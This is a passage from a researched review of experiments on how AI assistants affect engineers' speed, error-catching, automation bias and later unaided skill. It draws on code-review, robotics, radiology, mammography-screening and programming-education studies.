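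Borg and colleagues ran an experiment in late 2024 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, and the median time was 30.7% lower with an AI assistant. For habitual AI users, the estimated speedup was 55.9%. This phase was observational, so the AI users may have differed from the others in ways that also made them faster.

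### Robotics engineers on two focus days

All of these participants were software developers. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026) instead studied four engineers who program industrial robots at AKE Technologies, a small or medium-sized German company. They had 7 to 14 years of experience with the simulator they use to build and test their programs. On two days eight weeks apart, they worked on six kinds of task from real projects, half of them with an AI agent and half without. One engineer missed the second day.

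With the agent, the engineers finished 4 of 21 tasks within the time limit, compared with 14 of 21 without it. One task was to extend a program by copying and adapting existing routines, one of the most common jobs at AKE. All three engineers who tried this with the agent were still working when the 60 minutes ran out. The four who did it by hand took 18 to 42 minutes.

The agent did help with repetitive code. Three of the four tasks that engineers finished with it involved writing routines to move between long lists of positions. One engineer took 18 minutes to do this by hand on the first day and 15 minutes with the agent on the second.

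For the debugging task, the head of the robotics team planted two syntax errors and six logic errors in a program. Over both days, engineers with the agent fixed 5 of 18 logic errors, and engineers without it fixed 19 of 24. Two of the three attempts with the agent ran out of time, so the engineers may not have reached some errors they could have recognized. The study counts only fixes, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

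Much of the trouble came from how the engineers used the agent. They asked it to make even trivial changes, such as adding a comma, and it regenerated large parts of the program each time. As the conversations grew longer, it moved away from solutions that had been correct. The agent also had access only to the code, while the engineers normally judge a program by watching the simulated robot move. Before the second day, Fares and Herbold gave the agent the programming manual. Its solutions then followed the company's standards more closely but did not work any better.

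Fares and Herbold do not call this a controlled experiment. The head of the team graded the work knowing which solutions came from the agent. Customer confidentiality ruled out cloud services, so the agent ran on GPT-OSS 120B, a model from 2025 that fits on a local server. The result is therefore weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026, but it may be a fair guide for companies that cannot send their code outside, which probably include some makers of safety-critical equipment. As in METR's first trial, the engineers' impressions of the AI were better than their results with it. They finished one task in nine with the agent on the second day, and afterwards still leaned slightly towards agreeing that it sped up their work, with an average of 3.33 out of 5.

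### Why the results disagree

The most quoted early result comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, in which Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) gave developers a very small task, writing a basic web server from scratch. Those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster. Becker and colleagues point out that the models had probably seen a lot of similar code in training.

| Study | Work | AI tools | Result with AI |
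|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Small new program | Code completion | 55.8% faster |
| Cui and colleagues | Developers' ordinary work | Code completion | 26% more tasks |
| Google's trial | One assigned task | Completion, chat and pasting aid | 21% faster |
| Borg and colleagues, first phase | New feature in an assigned program | Assistants of late 2024 | 30.7% less time |
| Becker and colleagues | Own tasks in a familiar project | Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 | 19% more time |
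| METR, follow-up | Own tasks in open-source projects | Tools of late 2025, including agents | 18% less time (returning developers), 4% less (new) |
| Fares and Herbold | Assigned tasks typical of the job | Agent on a local model | 4 of 21 tasks finished in time, against 14 of 21 without |

Familiarity with the code explains part of the pattern. The developers in METR's first trial already knew most of what an assistant could tell them, while someone assigned a program has to learn how it works first. Familiarity may also explain why the results on seniority conflict. A senior Google developer on an assigned task has years of general skill but no special knowledge of that code, so AI can supply that knowledge and the developer can judge whether it is right. This is still a guess, because no trial has varied seniority and familiarity separately.

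Better tools probably explain why the returning developers' result changed from slower to faster, although the two intervals overlap slightly and only ten of the 16 came back. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) tests the effect of newer models more directly. Participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

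This pilot had no group without AI, so the speedup is on top of whatever Opus 4.6 already contributed. The task also suits AI because a computer can measure a script's running time automatically. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reports a contrary result in its title and notes that experiments with assigned tasks can't show whether developers get more done in their jobs.

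The choice of measure also matters. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed the research and counted 187 indicators of productivity or related outcomes, of which a typical study uses five. Even trials with similar measures disagree. According to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's developers, some randomized field experiments found that developers merged significantly more changes into the main code, while others found no significant difference.

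An engineer who maintains braking software works much like the developers in METR's first trial, with old code, strict standards and a lot of unwritten knowledge. The follow-up suggests that newer tools can help even under those conditions. But these experiments all tested programming and closely related work, and none measured how long a hazard analysis takes with AI or how good the result is.

### Work that the clock leaves out

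METR's first trial measured the time developers spent on their own work, including corrections after review, but not the time reviewers spent. Suppose AI saves a programmer 30 minutes on a change but makes the change harder to follow, so two reviewers each need 20 more minutes. The trial would record a 30-minute saving even though the team lost ten minutes overall. This may be common with agents. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found, in data from 718 firms, that reviews took longer and more changes needed revision after firms adopted agents.

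Time comparisons are also valid only if the finished work is equally good. That seems roughly true of METR's first trial, where the projects' reviewers were strict and submissions looked similar in quality with and without AI. In the follow-up, some developers said that the quality of their work, including how many tests they wrote, differed with and without AI. An engineer can also save time by thinking less. Someone who programs the three-second brake hold without asking when a moving car could have four stationary wheels will finish sooner, and the recorded time won't show that they skipped the question.

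Errors that surface later are even harder to count. The second phase of *Echoes of AI* comes closest to measuring them, because it had new developers extend programs from the first phase, some written with AI and some without. Borg and colleagues assigned the developers at random, and they worked without AI. Those extending AI-assisted programs did not differ significantly from the others in how long they took or in the quality of their code, and any effect of the original developer's use of AI, good or bad, was probably small.

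The study by Borg and colleagues is good evidence against the claim that AI assistants always produce code that is hard for the next developer to work with, at least for a small web application and the tools of 2024. But it measured how easily others could build on the code, and its quality score, which runs from 1 to 10, penalizes patterns that make code hard to read. Clearly written code for a car's brake hold would therefore score well even if it kept the brakes on while the car slid across ice.

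## Experiments on catching errors with AI help at hand

People who check engineering work now often see an AI tool's opinion while they do it. Psychologists began studying that situation decades before coding agents existed, mostly with students and pilots in flight simulators.

### Complacency and automation bias in the simulator

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews two lines of experiments. In the first, a participant does several jobs at once, such as steering a simulated aircraft and managing its fuel, while an automatic system watches the engine gauges. Now and then the system fails to report an abnormal reading, and the researchers count how many of these failures the participant catches. People who have nothing else to do catch most of them, but people with other work catch far fewer. This effect, which researchers call complacency,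 is stronger if the system has been reliable until then.

In the second line of experiments, a decision aid recommends actions, and the researchers make some of its advice wrong. They count the two kinds of automation bias separately. A reviewer makes an omission error by approving the braking change because the tool reported no problem, and a commission error by changing a correct timer because the tool flagged it.

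Experts make these errors too. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. Practice did not remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. They explain both by how people divide their attention. When several tasks compete for it, people give less attention to the one a machine usually does well, which is sensible most of the time. An experienced pilot who knows what an odd reading means can still miss it by not looking at the gauge, or by looking without taking it in. This probably also explains why warnings did so little. A warning changes what people intend to do, but they are still busy with other tasks and the machine still usually works, so their attention keeps shifting elsewhere.

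The simulator results may overstate the problem for unhurried code reviews, but they fit rushed ones better. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its unit tests. A reviewer who relied on either assumption would miss the ice problem.

### Professional reviewers with a machine-written review

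The experiment closest to everyday engineering is about code review. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) recruited 29 developers with an average of 11.4 years of programming experience, all but one of whom were working professionals. They planted 48 faults in 12 small programs of 75 to 528 lines. The faults included duplicated code, comments that contradicted the code, and logic errors, but nothing as obvious as a crash.

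The developers wrote 72 reviews, 24 under each of three conditions. In the first, they started without an existing review. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and could keep, change or delete its comments. The third imitated a future tool that misses nothing. The researchers listed every planted fault themselves, had ChatGPT reword the list, and told participants that a machine had produced it.

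| | By hand | Starting from ChatGPT's review | Starting from the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults reported (typical review) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on by the whole group | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (average) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence in the review, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

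ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted faults on average, and the developers who used them found only 50% in total. Developers who reviewed the code by hand found about half of the faults. If those using ChatGPT's reviews had found the same share of the remaining 58%, they would have reached about 71%, assuming that the faults ChatGPT missed were no harder for people to find than the others. One missed fault was in a number converter, which used base 8 for hexadecimal numbers instead of base 16.

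The developers kept 89% of ChatGPT's points on average, and they mostly commented where it had commented. In one version of the number converter, three reviewers working by hand raised eight issues in places that neither of the other two had commented on. Three reviewers who started from ChatGPT's review raised only three such issues. Teams that assign a second reviewer hoping they will look where the first did not gain less from it if both start from the same machine-written review.

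The longer reviews were not proportionally more useful. Two developers from outside the study rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted faults averaged 2.2, the extra issues people found by hand 1.8, and ChatGPT's extra issues 1.6. Reviewers also saved no measurable time. The differences in minutes could be due to chance, and even reviewers with the complete list had to read each comment, understand it and check it against the code.

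With 24 reviews per condition, the study cannot rule out that ChatGPT's review affected whether reviewers reported the planted faults. The best estimate is almost no change in the odds of reporting a fault, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the odds to about double. If reviewers find a fault half the time without ChatGPT's review, they could find it anywhere from 33% to 66% of the time with it. The programs were also small and new to the reviewers, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

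A better tool would move the result towards the third column, where reviewers were given a complete list of the planted faults and reported nearly all of them. They also added 5.6 issues of their own on average, so the list did not stop them from looking further. Because every comment on the list was correct, this condition cannot show whether they would have rejected a wrong one.

### Strong and weak designers

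AI advice can also hurt people who would have done well without it. *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams* (Zhang, Raina and colleagues, 2021) compared teams with and without advice from a deep-learning system on an engineering design problem that changed abruptly partway through. The AI improved the early results of low-performing teams but worsened the results of high-performing teams both before and after the change. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams* reports that the teams designed truss bridges, and that those with AI led at first but later did no better than the others, or worse.

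Zhang and colleagues say strong teams with the AI had an "illusion of success". These teams also reported less mental demand, which would fit people thinking less because a suggestion was already on the screen. The university's summary instead mentions cognitive overload, so the mechanism is unsettled. The result is also unsettled, because *Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams* (2022) reports that teams working with AI performed better, adapted better to disruptions and explored more of the possible designs. It concludes that AI lets people "think more and act less". Together, the two studies suggest that the effect depends on the tool and the set-up, and neither establishes that AI generally harms strong designers.

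A related experiment varied the quality of the advice directly. *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?* (Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2022) analysed data from 100 mechanical engineering students who improved a truss one step at a time. For each of 20 problems, the student chose a step, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Each student was randomly assigned an AI that was right either 80% or 20% of the time.

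Judging by the scores, the students' own first choices were right only about a third of the time. A student with the good AI could therefore do well by accepting all its advice, and skill made little difference to the final score (a correlation of 0.11, which could be chance). With the poor AI, more skilled students scored higher (a correlation of 0.33). This would be expected if expertise matters mainly when the tool is wrong, but with 50 students per group, the difference between the two correlations could also be chance.

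Skilled students did not accept the AI's suggestions noticeably less often than weak students, even when four in five suggestions were bad. Students with lower self-confidence relied more on the poor AI, and self-confidence among the students using that AI had little to do with actual skill. Carnegie Mellon's summary describes a vicious circle in which people blame themselves for the AI's failures, lose confidence and then rely on it more. The students chose correctly 33% of the time without AI, so a structural engineer might well break out of this circle sooner.

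### Security and misplaced confidence

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people, most of them students, security-related programming tasks such as encrypting a message. Participants with an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI code model, wrote less secure code overall than participants without it, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Those who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their instructions produced fewer vulnerabilities.

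Codex is several generations old, so the experiment is poor evidence about how much insecure code an engineer would produce with an agent in 2026. The finding about confidence depends less on the model, and two other studies found similar overconfidence. Zhang's strong teams overrated their results, and the developers in METR's first trial overrated their speed. Tufano's reviewers are an exception, because their confidence hardly changed even when the list they were given was complete.

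### Professionals given wrong advice

The clearest measurements of how much experience helps when the AI is wrong come from studies of radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

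| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, there was no discernible difference in accuracy among the three groups of radiologists, who were divided by experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced group was right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still erred in more than half of cases. A hospital that evaluated its radiologists only on cases where the AI was right would miss this difference.

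The result could be too pessimistic, because the experiment was a simulation in which no patient depended on the answers, and a clinic would soon stop using a tool that was wrong 30% of the time. It could also be too optimistic, because the simulator research found that people monitor a consistently reliable system less well than an unreliable one.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes two further experiments with similar results. Readers' accuracy fell when an AI missed a cancer, and physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a language model's erroneous advice. The second result agrees with Parasuraman and Manzey's finding about instructions. It does not show that the training was worthless, which would require a comparison with untrained physicians. Sánchez rates the evidence of harm as weaker than the evidence of benefit, because it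 comes from single, small or non-randomized studies while the evidence of benefit comes from large trials.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that randomly assigned access to GPT-4 among 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the model, such as developing ideas for a new product, consultants with access completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better work. The researchers also designed a task that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, which required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes that changed what the numbers meant. About 84% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. A short introduction to using the model did not prevent this decline in accuracy.

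The interview notes, like the fact that locked wheels on ice read zero, provide context that overturns an answer which looks sound from the numbers alone. The consultants using AI could have found that context, because most of their colleagues without AI did.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence on the other side comes from a trial in real care that was much larger than any of these experiments. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The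 program also marked suspicious areas on mammograms with scores of 8 or above.

Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both groups wrongly flagged 1.5% of healthy women, so d′, the measure used earlier for reviewers, was higher with AI (about 3.03, compared with 2.81). Radiologists with AI were therefore better at telling women with cancer from healthy women, rather than simply readier to raise the alarm. They also did about 44% less reading.

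The raw counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) make the gain look a little less simple. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Each detection percentage is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers.

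| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 420 | 355 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer surfaced in the two years afterwards, a 12% drop that could be due to chance. Some of the additional cancers would presumably have surfaced later, so finding them early may have helped, but others might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis. The trial is still strong evidence that radiologists with AI found more cancers with far less work, and there was no sign that they missed more.

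### Why that arrangement worked

The program mainly directed radiologists' attention, assigning one reader to mammograms that were unlikely to show cancer and two to those that were likely to. This works only if its scores are accurate. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* evaluated the program on Norwegian screening data. The version used in the Swedish trial gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. A newer version raised the first figure to 94% and left the second unchanged, so it had improved mostly on cancers that radiologists were already finding.

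A radiologist still read every image, so a low score alone never cleared a woman. According to ecancer, these radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and developers had trained and tested the program on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. The radiologists also answered the same question every time, and a biopsy or a later diagnosis eventually showed whether they were right. The trial compared standard screening with screening that used both the program's sorting and its marks on the images, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gain.

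Other screening programmes have hidden the AI's results from the readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Cases with a high enough AI score then went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This way, the AI can add cancers the radiologists missed without leading them to dismiss any during their own reading. Tufano and colleagues recommend a similar approach for code, with the automated review shown only after the human reviewer has finished. They expect this to find more faults but not to save time.

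### More errors caught, and fewer of the tool's own

The mammography trial and Dratsch's experiment measure different things, so their seemingly opposite results can both hold for the same people. The trial counted all cancers together, while Dratsch and colleagues looked separately at the cases where the machine was wrong. In an example with invented numbers, a reviewer checks 100 faulty changes, first without a tool and then with one that flags 80 of the faults and misses 20.

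| Faults | Number | Caught without the tool | Caught with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool flags them | 80 | 60 | 76 |
| The tool misses them | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| All | 100 | 74 | 82 |

With the tool, the reviewer misses 18 faults instead of 26. But among the faults that the tool misses, the number that the reviewer also misses rises from 6 to 14. A manager who looks at the bottom row will therefore see a better reviewer, while an investigator who looks only at accidents will mostly see faults that both the tool and the reviewer missed.

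The tool's overall effect depends on how many faults it flags. At these rates, the reviewer's catch rate rises by 20 percentage points for flagged faults and falls by 40 for the others, so the tool helps overall only if it flags more than two thirds of all faults. If it flagged 60 of the 100, the reviewer would catch 69 with it and 73 without it. Dell'Acqua's last task is the extreme case, because the researchers chose it so that the model would tend to fail. As models improve, more work moves into the top row, and the overall result should improve.

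The count also treats all faults as equal. In the example, the tool adds 16 catches in the top row and loses 8 in the second. If the faults the tool misses do more than twice as much harm on average as those it flags, the reviewer catches more faults with the tool, but the ones that get through do more harm in total. This is quite possible for brakes, because a missing hazard can kill someone and is harder for a tool to flag than the mistyped timer, which the tool will reliably flag but a test would have caught anyway.

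### How far engineering resembles screening

Some code review resembles screening. Certain security flaws and memory errors recur across thousands of programs, and engineers can confirm each one by running the code. A company with good records of these flaws could use them to train or test a scoring tool, then assign two reviewers to high-scoring changes and one to low-scoring changes. Whether this would match the Swedish result depends on how accurate the score is. It could fail on the braking change, which alters a few lines and one number. A score based on how the code looks would probably rate that change low, so only one reviewer would check it.

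Hazard analysis is much less like screening. No one has 200,000 labelled examples of requirements with a missing hazard, the question differs for each system, and a missed hazard may not come to light until an accident years later. A closer medical comparison is a trial that Sánchez reviews, in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

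Those doctors gained almost nothing from a tool that was better than they were at the task, so too much trust was not their problem. An engineer could likewise dismiss a correct warning about ice because the rest of the agent's list seemed far-fetched. Better models alone will not remove that problem, and telling engineers to be more sceptical would make it worse. However, this evidence comes from one trial with an older model and written cases, and Sánchez found no other randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis.

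An engineering team can find out which errors its own reviewers make by planting faults, as Tufano and colleagues did, and scoring the faults the tool flags separately from those it misses. Missed faults get harder to study as tools improve. To get 20 of them, the team has to plant 100 faults if the tool misses 20%, but 1,000 if it misses 2%.

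## Experiments on what people can do without the AI afterwards

In other experiments, people work with AI and are then tested without it. They may do poorly on the test for three reasons. Suppose the carmaker adds a radar that measures the car's speed over the ground, and an engineer has an agent write the code that reads it. She may never learn how such a radar behaves, for example over standing water. She may know radars well but not know what is in the code she has just submitted. Or, after years of leaving this work to agents, she may have lost a skill she once had.

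Most of the experiments described here took each person no more than a few hours, which is long enough to test whether people learn something new and whether they know their own recent work. Losing an established skill takes much longer, so researchers have to look for it in professionals who have worked with automation for months or years.

### Learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers two small tasks in Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. All of them used Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution. The developers had 35 minutes for the tasks, and then all of them took a quiz on Trio without AI. They knew about the quiz beforehand but were told to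 work as fast as possible.

The developers with AI scored 50% on average and those who coded by hand scored 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the hand-coders' score, though some summaries wrongly call it a 17% reduction. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is closer to 15 percentage points. It equals 0.738 standard deviations (p = 0.01), so if scores follow a bell curve, the average developer with AI did worse than about 77% of those without it. The developers with AI finished about two minutes faster, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

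The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find and explain a fault in code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score. They plausibly suggest that developers without AI learned more because they fixed more errors themselves. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical developer with AI. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them alone gave developers practice in what the quiz tested. Typing by itself seemed to teach little, since developers who retyped the assistant's code took longer than those who pasted it but scored no better.

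We can't tell from the quiz how much the AI users learned, because nobody took it without doing the tasks first. If people who hadn't done the tasks would have scored 30% from general knowledge of Python, the hand-coders gained 37 points and the AI users gained 20, or 54% as much. If they would have scored 45%, the AI users gained only 23% as much. In Caosun and Aral's example with the better tool, AI users must learn at least 39% as much as they would without AI to avoid a long-run loss, and that threshold is between the 23% and 54% calculated here.

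### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the developers with AI and sorted 24 of them into six patterns.

| How the developers used the AI | Number | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
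| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it debug or check their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 developers in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the hand-coders, and the other 12 averaged 33%. But the developers chose their own patterns, and a stronger programmer may be more likely to ask about concepts and also do better on any quiz, so these averages don't establish that engineers who ask for explanations can use AI and still learn as much. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) likewise treats the average effect of having AI as causal, because access was randomly assigned, and the contrast between patterns as only descriptive. The groups are also small, with two to seven people each, so one unusual person can change a group's average considerably.

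### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized trials with 1,222 people recruited online. In two of them, participants practised on fraction problems, either alone or with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The third trial used the same design with reading comprehension. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

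| Trial | Solved afterwards, AI group | Solved afterwards, no AI | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but anyone with the assistant could meet that threshold by copying its answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. In the second trial, they based exclusions on a test everyone took before the assistant was available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in how often people skipped problems could have been due to chance.

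These adults had presumably learned fractions at school, and fifteen minutes with an assistant can hardly have erased that skill. They may instead have missed the practice that the others got. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, so people give up sooner. That would matter for catching errors, since a reviewer has to keep looking after finding nothing in the first ten minutes. But an engineer responsible for a car's brakes has far more reason to persist than someone paid a few dollars regardless of their answers. Nobody retested the participants later, so the effect may have worn off within the hour.

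The second trial also shows why comparing people by how they used the assistant can mislead. People who said they mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Shen and Tamkin found a similar split. However, the 37 people who had the assistant but reported not using it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that never had it. Both groups had practised without AI help, so the 12-point difference presumably reflects either chance or the kind of people who turn down an assistant. The pretest had found no significant difference between the groups. People who prefer hints may likewise differ from people who want answers in ways that a short pretest does not detect.

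### Hints instead of answers

A trial can avoid this problem by assigning the kind of help at random. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school, who practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group used only textbooks and notes, and another had a chatbot much like ChatGPT. A third had a version that guided pupils with hints and drew on teachers' input, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education*.

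Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without AI, then 17% worse in an exam taken without it, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). This 17% is a relative drop in marks, unlike the 17 percentage points in the Trio experiment. The version that gave hints largely prevented the loss. Because the pupils did not choose which kind of help they got, this is much stronger evidence that the kind of help matters than the patterns of use are.

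It is less clear how an engineering team could copy the remedy. A teacher can prepare hints because they already know the answer to an exercise, but nobody starts with a list of the hazards of a new braking function. Engineers would also lose most of the time an agent saves them if it only offered hints and left them to write the code. That might be reasonable for someone in their first months with a new system, but few companies would accept it for everyone.

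### Knowing one's own code

An engineer can know a language and a domain well and still not understand a program that an agent wrote for her. *More Code, Less Understanding* (Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, 2026) measured how well 69 people understood programs they had produced with and without AI. Fourteen were professional developers, and most of the rest were students. Each person did one programming task with AI and one without, and had up to 75 minutes for each. An OpenAI model then wrote questions about that person's code, such as where the program checks a limit or why the person had chosen a certain approach. The researchers discarded trivial or meaningless questions and graded the answers without knowing whether the person had used AI.

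The median participant completed 84% of the task with AI and 35% without it. The median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI and 100% without it. After adjusting for the task, experience and other differences, Martin-Lopez and colleagues estimate that AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 11.

This loss seems small given that people finished more than twice as much work, but the questions may have been too easy to reveal all of it. Many people without AI answered every question correctly, and everyone could look at their code while answering. The loss was largest where AI helped most, which was in writing a set of tests from scratch. Master's students who did this answered an average of 55% of the questions correctly with AI and 93% without it. Only 12 students did this task, so the size of the gap is uncertain.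 The result still matters because tests are among the first things engineers hand to agents, and someone who cannot explain what a test covers will struggle to notice what it leaves out.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, came closer to measuring error-catching. They had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short Java method by hand and another with a chat assistant. For a third method, participants only read a description of what it should do. The researchers then planted faults in all three methods, such as a plus sign changed to a minus or a number off by one, and asked participants to find them without AI.

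| | Written by hand | Written with AI | Written by someone else or an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Marked places that were not faults | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Found faults that people noticed by remembering the original code | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

People's familiarity with code they had produced with AI was about 60% of the way from unfamiliar code to code they had written themselves. Writing prompts, judging the output and fitting it into the program therefore taught them a good deal about it. AI also saved about ten minutes of writing time, while the later search took only 30 seconds longer. The more serious drawback was that people missed one more fault in every 12. Ten participants said they had checked the AI's code only superficially, and one described the approach as "tests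 pass, zap, done". Participants did not make up for this by testing more, as they ran their programs and tests about as often with AI as without it.

These programs were each a single method long, and participants searched them for faults in the same session. Participants relied heavily on memory, which would probably help less after a month or in a program of a million lines. Like the mistyped timer in the braking example, each planted fault made the code disagree with a correct description shown beside it. Because the descriptions were always correct, the experiment cannot show whether people who write code by hand are more likely to question a requirement that doesn't account for ice.

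Participants who rated their understanding of their code higher found faults faster, so they had some idea of how well they understood it. This is more encouraging than the overconfidence in some of the experiments on working with AI. But 18 of the 33 who gave ratings rated their understanding of their handwritten and AI-assisted code the same.

The assistant in this experiment was a chat window, so people still had to move code into the program and make it work, which agents do for them. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared agents with chatbots among 54 students who built a website. According to Oertel and colleagues' summary, students with an agent did substantially worse than students with a chatbot on questions about what their own code contained and what it was for. If professionals respond similarly, experiments with chat assistants overestimate how much people know about the code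 that agents write for them.

Two smaller experiments found no overall loss of understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), 15 participants extended existing software with and without GitHub Copilot. Copilot improved their performance but not their understanding of the code. *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found no major difference in comprehension among 21 people, although those who let the AI lead did well only while they had it. With so few participants, these experiments could have detected only a large difference.

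### Tests after a delay

All of these code experiments tested people almost immediately, when a gap might still be temporary. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested people again two days later. They gave 55 computer science students three exercises in C, with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. Students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the exercises, and the others scored 69%. On questions about the work, the ChatGPT users scored lower than the others, with 41% against 53% immediately afterwards and 39% against 52% after 48 hours.

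Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the gap came from what students had taken in during the exercises. After two days, 41% of the ChatGPT users could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others. The ChatGPT users had spent 16 minutes on the exercises, while the others had spent 24. Nobody asked them to study the solution in the eight minutes they saved, so the experiment does not test the hopeful case for AI, in which engineers put the saved time into understanding and judgement.

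Results from other delayed tests are mixed. *It's Complicated* (2026) describes an experiment with 69 beginners aged 10 to 17, in which an AI code generator improved learners' work during practice. When tested without it, those who had used it did not differ significantly in overall score from other learners, either immediately or a week later. The AI may have done no harm, or the loss may have been too small for the experiment to detect. By contrast, Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates had lasting losses after AI-assisted coursework. All of these participants were pupils or students. No trial appears to have given senior engineers AI for unfamiliar work and tested them again a week or more later.

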